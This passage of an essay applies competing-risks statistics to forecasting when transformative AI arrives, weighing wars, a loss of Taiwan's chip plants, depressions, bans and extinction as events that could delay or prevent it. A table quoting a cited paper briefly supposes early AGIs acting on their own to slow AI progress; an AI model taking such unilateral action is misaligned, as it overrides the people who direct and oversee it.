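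This odd definition is useful because a single rate determines the cumulative incidence. Researchers with data on many patients can therefore estimate directly how a patient's characteristics affect the overall risk. In the heart-failure study, cancer made little difference to the rate at which living patients died of heart disease. But it lowered the subdistribution hazard of cardiac death by 18%, because patients with cancer were more likely to die of something else first.

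The subdistribution hazard merges the prospects of AI research and the danger of catastrophe into one rate, which loses information for a forecaster of AI, who has one world and no such data. It also works badly for a forecast that is revised over time. Anyone forecasting AI at the end of 2100 would know that the work had not stopped, so the hazard to use would be 2%, not 1.3%. Bonneville, Beyersmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multiple Imputation of Missing Covariates When Using the Fine–Gray Model* that separate subdistribution hazard models for two events can produce a total probability above 100%.

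Their description of the subdistribution hazard is still useful for AI. They give every person who has a competing event an event time of infinity. A forecaster can likewise record "never" as an arrival date of infinity and give it its own probability, so that the probabilities of all the dates still add up to 100%.

### The pre-empted share

In the long run, the naive curve in the illustrative case rises to 100%, but the cumulative incidence levels off at 87.0%. Of the 18.2% of futures still undecided at the end of 2100, AI eventually arrives in about seven out of eight, and something stops the work in the others. Adding these later stops to the earlier ones gives the pre-empted share. If both hazards are constant, it is

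h_stop / (h_AI + h_stop)

which is 0.3 / 2.3, or 13.0%. In every year there are 0.3 stops for every 2 arrivals, so whenever the wait ends, the chance that a stop ended it is 0.3 out of 2.3. The rule even works when the hazards change, provided that the ratio between them stays the same and the wait eventually ends.

The rule applies only to futures in which AI is possible. If AI is impossible in 10% of futures, the total probability that it is never built is 10% plus 13.0% of the other 90%, or 21.7%.

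The pre-empted share depends heavily on how soon AI is likely to come. The figures below assume a stop hazard of 0.2% a year.

| Yearly hazard of AI | Average wait if nothing stops the work | Pre-empted share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 2.0% |
| 2% | 50 years | 9.1% |
| 1% | 100 years | 16.7% |

The stop hazard is the same in all three rows, and only the average wait differs. When the share is small, it is approximately the stop hazard multiplied by the average wait. This gives 2% for a ten-year wait. For a 100-year wait it gives 20%, which is too high because the multiplication also counts stops after the first.

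Conversely, slowing AI down makes it more likely that something else stops it first. Koller and colleagues describe an imaginary trial in which a treatment halves the rate of death from the disease under study and leaves the rate of other deaths unchanged. The share of patients who eventually die of other causes rises from a third to a half, because more of them live long enough to do so. Likewise, if a law halved the hazard of AI from 2% to 1% a year and left the stop hazard at 0.3%, the pre-empted share would rise from 13.0% to 23.1%.

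A forecaster who is unsure how soon AI will come should average the pre-empted shares, not the hazards. Suppose the forecaster thinks the hazard of AI is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year, with a stop hazard of 0.2%. The pre-empted share is 2.0% in the first case and 16.7% in the second, for an average of 9.3%. Applying the rule to the average AI hazard of 5.5% would give only 3.5%. That is too low because the average hazard is right only for the first year. If AI fails to arrive for several decades, its hazard was probably 1% all along, and a stop has the most time to happen in those futures.

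Short timelines reduce the pre-empted share only if the stop hazard does not rise along with the hazard of AI. If a race between countries multiplied both by five, AI would come sooner but the share would stay the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes "state hazard", which builds up with every month that a model of a given capability exists, from "step hazard", which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. The paper is concerned with an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but the distinction applies to anything that could stop the work. The risk of an asteroid strike or natural pandemic builds up with time, as state hazard does, so faster progress gives them less time to happen. But if reaching transformative AI took ten steps, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that ended the research for good, the total risk from those steps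 would be 9.6% whether they took ten years or fifty.

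## Why the date AI would otherwise have arrived cannot be recovered

The naive arrival curve shows how soon transformative AI would arrive if nothing could stop the work, but only if the date of AI is independent of the events that could stop it. Suppose that a war ends AI research for good in 2050. AI might otherwise have arrived in 2051, in 2300 or never, and we could not tell which. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that even someone who knew exactly how often each outcome occurs, and when, could not work out from that alone how the unobserved dates are distributed.

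### Two dates for every future

In the latent-time model, each future has two dates. T_AI, the latent arrival time, is when AI would arrive if nothing stopped the work. It is infinite in a future where AI is impossible. T_stop is when something would permanently stop the work if AI did not arrive first. Observers see only the earlier date. If AI arrives in 2045, they learn that T_stop is later than 2045, but not how much later.

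A forecaster's beliefs about both dates together form a joint distribution:

H(t₁, t₂) = the probability that T_AI is later than t₁ and T_stop is later than t₂

Setting t₂ to 0 removes the condition on stops, so H(t₁, 0) is the probability that AI would not have arrived by t₁ in a world without stops. Tsiatis, who was thinking of laboratory animals exposed to several diseases, called this a net survival probability. Subtracting it from 1 gives the latent arrival probability, which a forecaster hopes to learn from the naive curve.

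### Tsiatis's theorem

Suppose we know, for every date, the probability that AI has arrived first and the probability that a stop has come first. Tsiatis showed that there is always a model with independent latent dates that produces exactly those probabilities. Infinitely many models with linked dates produce them too. David Cox had already pointed out the problem for two risks in 1959, according to *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013), and a later statistician called it an "identifiability crisis".

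The proof has two steps. To see AI arrive at time t, observers need T_AI to fall at t and T_stop to be later than t. The rate of arrivals at t is therefore the rate at which H falls as t₁ increases, measured at the point where t₁ and t₂ both equal t:

rate of arrivals at t = −∂H/∂t₁, at t₁ = t₂ = t

The outcomes show how H behaves only where the two dates are equal, but the net survival probability H(t, 0) depends on how H behaves elsewhere.

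Tsiatis then built an independent model from the outcomes alone. Dividing the rate of arrivals at time t by S(t), the probability that neither event has happened by then, gives the cause-specific hazard h_AI(t). The same division for stops gives h_stop(t). In the new model, T_AI and T_stop are independent and follow these two hazards. Because S(t) depends only on the hazards, it is the same as in the original process, and so is the rate of arrivals, h_AI(t) × S(t). The construction works whatever process produced the outcomes.

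In the illustrative case with 100,000 futures, something stops the work in 300 of them during 2027. In a linked model, the date AI would otherwise have arrived in those 300 futures could be the day after the stop, a thousand years later, or never. The counts of arrivals and stops are the same in every case.

Tsiatis also warned that if researchers assume independence and their calculated outcomes match the observed ones, the match is not evidence of independence. An independent model can always be found that matches the observed outcomes.

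### An example where independence misleads

Tsiatis chose a simple joint distribution to show how large the error can be:

H(t₁, t₂) = exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − θt₁t₂)

with λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and θ = 0.1, and time in arbitrary units. The term containing θ links the two dates. If t₂ is 0, that term and the one containing μ both vanish, so the true net survival from the first risk is e^(−0.1t). At t = 4 it is e^(−0.4), or 0.67.

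Someone who sees only the outcomes would find that the first risk has a cause-specific hazard of λ + θt, which rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.5 at t = 4. The cumulative hazard by then is λt + θt²/2 = 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. If they treated the risks as independent, they would calculate a net survival of e^(−1.2), or 0.30, and conclude that the first risk acting alone would kill 70% of the animals by t = 4, although it would really kill 33%.

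The calculation goes wrong because the animals that would survive the second risk longest die soonest from the first. Over time, the second risk therefore leaves a growing share of animals that are vulnerable to the first, and the calculation applies their high death rate to the whole population. With a weaker link between the risks, θ = 0.02, it gives 0.57, much closer to the true value. Lindqvist (2006) works through the same distribution in *Competing Risks*, an article on the reliability of machines, and notes that observations cannot distinguish it from a matching model in which the risks are independent.

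### Peterson's bounds

The outcomes do put limits on the latent arrival probability. Let G_AI(t) be the probability that T_AI is no later than t, and F_stop(t) the probability that something has stopped the work by t. Peterson (1976), in *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions*, derived bounds that come to this when there are two risks:

F_AI(t) ≤ G_AI(t) ≤ F_AI(t) + F_stop(t)

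The lower bound is the cumulative incidence of AI. The latent probability equals the lower bound if AI would not have arrived by t in any of the stopped futures, and equals the upper bound if AI would have arrived by t in all of them.

With an arrival hazard of 2% a year and a stop hazard of 0.3%, the probability that AI would arrive by 2100 if nothing stopped the work lies between 71.1% and 81.8%. Assuming the two risks are independent gives 77.2%, which implies that AI would have arrived by 2100 in 57% of the futures where something stopped the work first. Observed outcomes cannot show whether the true share is 57%, 10% or 90%.

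The gap between the bounds is the probability of a stop, so the missing dates matter little when stops are rare. By 2050 the range is only 36.9% to 42.4%. But if the stop hazard were also 2% a year, the range for 2100 would be 47.4% to 94.8%, and a naive curve would be very weak evidence about the latent date.

Bedford and Meilijson (1997) confirmed in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* that the latent probability can reach either bound at any single date if the outcome probabilities change smoothly over time. But not every curve between the bounds is possible. At any date, the gap between the latent curve and the cumulative incidence is the share of futures that were stopped but in which AI would otherwise have arrived by then, and this share can never shrink. If the latent curve touched its upper bound of 54.3% in 2060, it would have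 to reach at least 78.2% by 2100.

Assuming a shape for the latent curve narrows the range further. If the latent hazard of AI is constant, a result of Bedford and Meilijson, explained by Lindqvist, implies that it is at least 2% a year and less than 2.3%. Assuming independence gives 2%, the lowest possible value. Engineers who assume independence therefore get the most optimistic failure rate consistent with their records, and a forecaster who did so would get the latest arrival date for AI.

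The same difficulty arises in dividing "never" into an impossible share and a pre-empted share. Of the hypothetical 100 futures, AI is impossible in 10, and something stops it in 8 where it is possible. If something eventually ends research in the 10 as well, an observer would count 82 arrivals and 18 stops. The count would be the same if AI were impossible in 2 and pre-empted in 16. Any particular split has to be justified in some other way, such as by arguments about brains and computers.

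### What could link the two dates

An arms race between countries could speed up AI and also make a war that ends research more likely, which would link early AI dates with early stops. A rich and stable world could instead link early AI dates with late stops, because it would pay for more research and face less danger of collapse.

The date of a ban could be linked more directly to the date AI would have arrived, because governments have most reason to ban AI when it looks close. Lindqvist describes a similar case in a factory, where a crew replaces a part because it shows signs of wear. The replacement date therefore depends on when the part would have failed.

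Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, calculated whether such links make the naive estimate too high or too low. They imagined five equal groups of patients with death rates in the ratio 1 to 5, some of whom would leave the study before dying. At the time when 60% of patients would have died if nobody had left, the naive estimate was 52% if the groups with the highest death rates left fastest and 68% if they left slowest.

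The AI case works the same way. Suppose AI has a hazard of 3% a year in half of all futures and 1% a year in the other half. Without stops, it would arrive by 2100 in 70.7% of all futures. In the arms-race version, the stop hazard is 0.5% a year in the fast half and 0.1% in the slow half. In the stable-world version, these two stop hazards are reversed. Within each half, the date AI would arrive and the date of a stop are independent.

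| Version | Latent chance of AI by 2100 | Naive estimate | Naive estimate if stop hazards are ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 70.7% | 69.5% | 62.0% |
| Stable world | 70.7% | 72.0% | 82.3% |

In an arms race, stops remove fast futures more often, so slow ones make up a growing share of the futures that have had neither AI nor a stop. Their low hazard of AI arrival puts the naive curve below the latent one. In the stable-world version, stops mostly remove slow futures and the naive curve is too high. Tsiatis's example has this second kind of link between stops and the speed of AI arrival. The errors are about one percentage point at the lower stop hazards, consistent with Slud and Rubinstein's finding that noticeable bias requires both a strong link and many departures.

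Which link is stronger for AI is a matter of judgement. Asteroid strikes have no obvious connection with the speed of research, so it is reasonable to assume the two are independent. For bans and for wars over AI, the naive curve is more likely to be too low.

Medical researchers face linked risks too. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer was essentially the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, although President Nixon had declared war on the disease in 1971. Deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen sharply, and the two diseases probably share underlying causes, so some people whom heart disease would once have killed may have lived long enough to die of cancer. In *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, Honore and Lleras Muney (2004) calculated bounds on progress against cancer without assuming that the two risks were independent. They estimated that the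 time until death from cancer had increased by about 10% for white men and 20% for white women, much more than earlier estimates had shown.

### Stating a belief that no outcome can check

Under Tsiatis's theorem, the latent date can still be meaningful, and some beliefs about it can be more reasonable than others. A forecaster may have good grounds for thinking that a ban in 2040 would come only a few years before AI would otherwise have arrived. If the ban happened, the laboratories' records would be relevant evidence outside the scope of the theorem, which covers only the date and type of the first event. The records would support an estimate of when AI would have arrived, but no later event could confirm it.

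Slud and Rubinstein offer a convenient way to state such a belief. Among patients who have not yet died of the disease under study, their ratio ρ is the death rate of those who have left the study divided by the death rate of those who remain. For AI, ρ is the hazard AI would have had in the stopped futures if work had continued, divided by its hazard in the futures where work did continue. If ρ is 1, the naive curve is correct, while 0 and infinity give Peterson's bounds. In the illustrative case, a forecaster confident only that ρ lies between one half and two would put the latent chance of AI by 2100 between 75.0% and 79.5%.

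They applied the method to 167 men in a prostate-cancer study who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blocked lung arteries, to estimate how many would have survived if only heart attacks could kill them. The naive estimate was that 31% would have been alive at 51 months. Peterson's bounds were 17% and 43%. Restricting ρ to between one half and two narrowed them to 26% and 36%, but that range was itself an assumption.

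Two forecasters can also agree about every observable probability and disagree about the probability that AI would have arrived without a stop. Suppose both give AI a 71.1% chance of arriving by 2100 and a stop a 10.7% chance of coming first, with the same hazards in every year. One thinks AI would otherwise have arrived by 2100 in all of the stopped futures, while the other thinks it would have arrived in none of them. Any rule that scores forecasts by what happens will give them the same score.

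Even the observable probabilities are hard to check. Tsiatis assumed that researchers knew them precisely, but humanity will observe at most one date and one type of event. If humanity goes extinct first, nobody will be left to evaluate the forecasts. If AI arrives in 2045, forecasters who thought this likely will deserve more credit than those who did not, but nobody will learn whether the probability of AI arriving first was 71% or 90%.

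### Why covariates do not rescue the AI case

Covariates are measured characteristics of the subjects, such as age or blood pressure. Heckman and Honoré proved in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that covariates can make the latent dates recoverable. In one version of their model, each covariate multiplies the hazard of each latent date by some factor, which can differ between the two risks. Heckman and Taber outline the proof in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*.

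Researchers first work out the factors by comparing the earliest failures of different kinds of subject. They then learn how the dates are linked by looking at a single moment across subjects whose factors take every possible combination of values. Finally, they look at subjects whose factor on the competing risk is close to zero. The competing risk almost never happens to these subjects, so researchers can almost always see the date of the other event.

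Estimating when AI would otherwise have arrived requires many subjects whose characteristics vary enormously. For AI, a researcher would need many civilizations, including some that face almost no danger of war, collapse or a ban. Individual countries are a poor substitute, because they share research and a single catastrophe could end the work in all of them.

Later work has relaxed the conditions but still requires many cases. Abbring and Van den Berg, in *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model*, weakened Heckman and Honoré's requirements and extended the result to subjects observed several times. *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions* (2023) relies on exclusion restrictions, usually factors known to affect one risk but not the other. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*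 (2026) drops the usual restrictions on the form of the latent dates and of the link between them, but its regression method still needs data on many subjects.

### Working with hazards alone

Prentice, Kalbfleisch, Peterson and colleagues (1978), in *The Analysis of Failure Times in the Presence of Competing Risks*, criticized latent dates for resting on unwarranted assumptions and lacking a physical interpretation. They proposed using cause-specific hazards instead, which researchers can estimate from what they observe. Those hazards are enough for anyone who wants to know only the probability that AI will arrive by 2100.

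Lindqvist defends latent dates because it often makes sense to use prior beliefs about mechanisms nobody can observe. A factory manager deciding how often to service a machine needs to know when it would have failed without servicing. AI forecasters sometimes need the latent date too, because survey respondents who are told to assume no major disruption are estimating that date.

Prentice and colleagues also argued that a question about removing a cause of failure is "not well posed" until someone specifies how the cause is removed. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002), in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, suggest exploring such questions by changing the hazards and seeing what follows. If governments halved the illustrative stop hazard to 0.15% a year by guarding against natural pandemics, and the hazard of AI stayed at 2%, the probability of AI by 2100 would rise from 71.1% to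 74.1%. If ending an arms race achieved the same reduction but also lowered the hazard of AI to 1.5%, the probability would fall to 64.1%.

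## Setbacks that delay AI and setbacks that prevent it

Most events that could permanently stop AI research, such as a war or a financial crash, would begin as interruptions from which people could recover. Sudden human extinction is the main exception. A forecaster who counts every war and crash as a permanent stop will therefore overestimate the chance that AI never arrives, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

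### A model with four states

The competing-risks model has three states: people are working on AI, AI has arrived, or something has ended the work for good. A more realistic model adds a fourth state, a setback, in which work has stopped but could resume. Suppose futures move between the states at these constant rates, chosen only for illustration.

| Rate | Move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a (arrival) | from progress to AI built | 3% a year |
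| s (setback) | from progress to setback | 1% a year |
| r (recovery) | from setback to progress | 2% a year |
| d (permanent loss) | from setback to AI permanently prevented | 0.1% a year |

Permanent loss would include, for example, the survivors of a nuclear war dying out before they could rebuild.

Let P be the probability that AI never arrives, starting from progress, and Q the same probability starting from a setback. During progress, the next event is a setback with probability s/(a + s), so

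P = s/(a + s) × Q

During a setback, the next event is either permanent loss, with probability d/(r + d), or recovery, with probability r/(r + d). Recovery returns the world to progress, where the probability is P again:

Q = (d + rP)/(r + d)

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for P gives

P = sd / (a(r + d) + sd)

With the illustrative rates, sd is 0.00001 and a(r + d) is 0.00063, so P is 1.6%. If every setback were permanent, P would be s/(a + s), or 25%. Setbacks in this example last 1/(r + d) years on average, or about 48 years, but 20 out of 21 end in recovery.

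The three-state formula still works if the stop hazard includes only the setbacks that prevent AI. That hazard is s × d/(r + d), or about 0.048% a year, and using it in h_stop/(h_AI + h_stop) gives the same 1.6%.

Setbacks affect the arrival date of transformative AI much more than the chance that it is never built. The next table starts at the beginning of 2027.

| Assumption | AI by the end of 2100 | AI never arrives |
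|---|---|---|
| No setbacks happen | 89.1% | 0% |
| Setbacks happen and most of them end | 78.8% | 1.6% |
| Every setback is permanent | 71.1% | 25.0% |

In the middle row, setbacks lower the chance of AI by 2100 by about ten percentage points. But at the end of 2100, AI development has permanently stopped in only 0.8% of futures. Another 10% are in a setback that may still end.

P depends heavily on how long recovery takes. If r were 20% a year, setbacks would last about five years and P would be 0.2%. If r were 0.2% a year, setbacks would last about 333 years and P would be 10%. The model assumes that AI cannot arrive during a setback, which makes P too high. If AI had even a 0.5% yearly chance of arriving during setbacks, P would fall to 1.2%. The model also assumes that research after a setback is as productive as before, which could make P too low, since people may forget what they knew.

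### When a stop lasts for ever

In this model no setback lasts for ever on its own. At a constant recovery rate, every setback would eventually end if nothing else happened first, and AI can be prevented only through d. For a stop to last for ever without any further disaster, the rate at which it lapses must fall over time. If r(t) is the lapse rate t years after the stop began, the probability that it never ends is

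exp(−∫₀^∞ r(t) dt)

This is above zero only if the integral is finite, which requires the lapse rate to fall fast enough. The table shows that a falling rate may not be enough, using three stops that all begin with a lapse rate of 1% a year.

| Lapse rate | Still in force after 50 years | After 1,000 years | After 100,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 61% | 0.005% | 0% | 0% |
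| 1% ÷ (1 + t/50) | 71% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| Halves every 50 years | 70% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

At the constant rate, 37% of stops are still in force after 100 years, and the people living under them could easily think they were permanent. The other two rates are both 0.5% after fifty years, and about seven in ten stops survive that long under each. It would be hard to tell these two rates apart from fifty years of history, even though every stop eventually ends under one of them and has about an even chance of lasting forever under the other.

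The longer a setback lasts, the greater the chance that it turns into permanent loss. At the illustrative 0.1% a year, that chance would reach 63% after 1,000 years. A global ban is the setback most likely to have a lapse rate that falls over time, because governments can build institutions to enforce it. A collapsed civilization may recover more slowly than any of the societies discussed below, which lose factories or money but keep their schools and libraries.

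### The chance of missing 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest, estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be doing nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The first five cover algorithms, learning speed, running costs, robots, and the production of chips and power, and their product is about 1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding several setbacks, which the paper calls "derailment".

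| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Judgement that governments would probably not stall AI, despite fears over jobs and security |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Judgement that early AGIs might warn people to slow down, or act to slow progress themselves |
| War | 70% | 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war delays AI past that year |
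| Pandemics | 90% | 95% for natural pandemics and 95% for engineered ones |
| Depression | 95% | 10% chance of a depression in 20 years, half of which would delay AI enough |

Multiplying the five gives a 38% chance of avoiding all of them, and the full chain of ten gives 0.4%.

The paper drew several objections online. One was that it committed the "multiple-stage fallacy", which makes almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps on the way to it. Another was that it counted only the surprises that slow AI down. One critic added three that could speed it up: an international race, breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule raised the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each a 1% chance would raise it to about 3%. One of the paper's authors agreed that it was reasonable to include such events.

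A more specific criticism of the war figure was that the world is supposed to have expanded chip production enormously by that point in the chain, so Taiwan should matter much less than it did in 2023. The same author conceded that their odds might be too closely tied to where chips were made at the time. Another critic thought about one in ten financial crises would seriously delay AI, rather than half of all depressions, because scientific papers, patents and the size of AI models showed no obvious slowdown after earlier crises.

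These objections concern when AGI would arrive. Asked whether a war over Taiwan would make AGI impossible, the author replied that it would not, and that the figures were the odds that such events would not delay AGI beyond 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably do so in the last few years, when a short delay would be enough to miss the deadline. They advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially, and they thought AGI had a much better chance of arriving after 2043.

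Their figures imply a 62% chance of at least one derailment in a world otherwise on course for transformative AI. The chance that it is never built is much lower, because a derailment may only delay it. If one derailment in 21 proved permanent, as in the four-state example, that chance would be about 3%. The true fraction of permanent derailments is probably lower than one in 21, since many of the delays they had in mind would last only a few years.

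### Losing Taiwan's chips

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's high-end computer chips, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. A Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off most of that supply, even if no factory were damaged. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote the chairman of TSMC, the island's main chipmaker, as saying that an invasion would leave its plants unable to operate because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software. Existing chips could keep research going for a limited time. They typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary.

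A replacement chip plant takes years to build. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an analysis of 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical range of three to five years. TSMC's American plants are at the slow end. The company announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, began construction in April 2021 (Republic World, *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion*) and was still increasing production there in July 2026 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). A possible TSMC plant in Texas would start construction in 2027, make its first chips in 2031 and reach full operation in 2032 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*).

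TSMC built in Arizona while its Taiwanese plants and engineers were available to help. After a war, other companies might have to build without them. They would also compete for machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that prints the most advanced chips. However, governments in a hurry might spend more and waive permits, and the Arizona plants are already a start.

Estimates of how long chip production would take to recover from a war over Taiwan vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that gives other firms 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another forecast in which world production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects that replacing the lost capacity "would take years". The Stimson Center, another think tank, thinks the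 United States would probably need decades to develop advantages like Taiwan's dense cluster of suppliers and large pool of skilled, affordable workers. AI research could resume long before then, using more expensive chips.

Cost would not make the loss permanent either. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), from the trade group SIA, estimated that making every region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion of additional upfront investment. TSMC alone has now pledged $265 billion in the United States. If recovery from the loss of Taiwan's plants took about 14 years on average (a recovery rate of about 7% a year), the four-state model would put the chance that transformative AI is never built at 0.5%. That result still assumes the illustrative 0.1% for permanent loss, which seems high for a world that has lost little besides its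 best chip factories.

The delay could still be considerable. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the length of task that AI can complete as a function of computing power and better algorithms. They concluded that this length grows in proportion to the growth of computing power, because spending on computers also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. When they applied OpenAI's projections of its future computing power, AI reached month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the existing trend would suggest. That delay comes from slower growth in computing power, and the loss of Taiwan could stop growth for several years. But their model rules out rapid software improvement without more chips. If AI systems can improve their own software that way, the delay would be shorter.

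### War between great powers

A wider war could do much more damage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that it could destroy data centres, power stations and the only sites that make some essential components, and that armies could draft engineers and take over the remaining chips. Many leading AI researchers live around San Francisco and London, and losing thousands of them could set the field back by years.

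War could come for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes this point about Taiwan and criticizes AI forecasters for leaving it out. When it was written, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027, which the piece considers a little high, and 37% before 2030. AI could also cause a war. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that if Chinese leaders decided the United States was close to a breakthrough, they might look for ways to slow it down. The setback rate s would then rise as AI drew nearer. Tripling s to 3% a year while a stayed at 3% would raise P from 1.6% to 4.5%.

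The danger that a war's damage becomes permanent matters more. If the rate of permanent loss during a setback were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, P would be 10%. Losing chip plants would barely affect that rate, but a large nuclear war might raise it a great deal, depending on whether the survivors could rebuild. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a forecasting tournament in which the median forecast for a nuclear war that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 2%. They put the chance of a great-power nuclear war by 2043 at 10% and thought that 70% of such wars would delay AI past that year, though very few of those delays need be permanent.

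Some wars might even bring AI forward, if governments began secret programmes to build it first. One critic of the paper put the chance of this at about 20% if Taiwan were invaded.

### Depressions and funding collapses

The Council on Foreign Relations expects an attack on Taiwan to cause a global depression. Vision of Humanity, which publishes research on peace and conflict, estimates that even a blockade would cut world output by 2.8% in its first year and cost $2.7 trillion. Such a crisis would disrupt chip supply, trade and investment at once, so a forecaster who added up separate chances for each would count the same crisis several times. It counts as one setback in the four-state model, and lasts until the slowest of the three has recovered.

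Past setbacks give some idea of how long a delay to AI might last. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that American applications for utility patents, which cover inventions, fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. Patents are a loose measure of progress, though, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that people invented a great deal in the 1930s. They also suggest that the mild recession of 1969 helped to delay interplanetary travel by decades, because Congress cut the budget for missions to follow Apollo. AI has many private investors in several countries, so one legislature could not delay it in the same way.

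Many investors could lose confidence in AI at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that chip shortages are unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030 if investment continues, but that nobody knows whether it will. Unlike a war, a funding collapse would not destroy chip plants or kill engineers, and published methods would remain available. Some engineers would move to other work and their unwritten skills would fade, so a long collapse would be harder to reverse than a short one. But later investors would have cheaper computers and better science to work with. A funding collapse would prevent transformative AI permanently only if the chance of anyone trying again fell towards zero in every country, even as trying became easier.

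## Human extinction from causes other than AI

Extinction is the simplest competing event because it leaves nobody to resume the work. In the four-state model, an asteroid that kills everyone would move the world straight from progress to permanent loss, with no setback in between. Only extinction before transformative AI counts, which rules out extinction caused by transformative AI.

Natural dangers have threatened people for as long as people have existed, so the length of human history is evidence about how likely they are to cause extinction. Nuclear weapons date only from the 1940s, and engineered pathogens are newer still, so estimates of the risk from them depend much more on judgement.

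### Natural causes

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high the natural extinction rate could be, given that our species has survived for about 200,000 years. That survival is evidence about all natural dangers combined, including undiscovered ones that a sum of known risks would omit.

If the hazard is constant at μ a year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a hazard of 1 in 87,000 a year, a species has a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance is roughly one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true hazard is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same 10% threshold gives a limit of 1 in 870,000. These figures are upper limits, not estimates,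 since a hazard close to zero would fit the record best.

Humanity's survival record could mislead because only a species that has survived can study its own survival. If people needed 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would belong to a species at least that old, however dangerous the world was. To test this effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the step from early humans to scientific observers. When that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the upper limit on annual extinction risk rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, even if the step is extremely unlikely in any year. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually quickly, and their scientists would find a short record.

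The bias is severe only if science can almost never arise early. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year could then fit the record, but our ancestors would have survived against odds of hundreds of millions to one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it overconfident to assume that an early start for science is less likely than that survival. They point out that some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

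Extinction rates in other species offer a check that depends less on human luck. A high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. That is well below the limit of 1 in 87,000 but slightly above the lowest figure, 1 in 870,000, which is a reason not to rely on that figure. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once in six million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years. That is more often than the limit of 1 in 87,000 allows for extinction, but people in South Africa thrived through the largest recent eruption, about 74,000 years ago.

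The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cite a warning that modern civilization may be fragile in ways that earlier people were not. For example, a new disease can now cross the world in a day. But natural disease would carry a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and most of the danger would then come from human activity.

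### Nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics

The best-known estimates for human causes come from the philosopher Toby Ord. His book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The term covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. A collapse of civilization with no recovery would also stop AI research, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship might not.

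In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the figures had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the extinction risk from climate change had come from the top of the old range.

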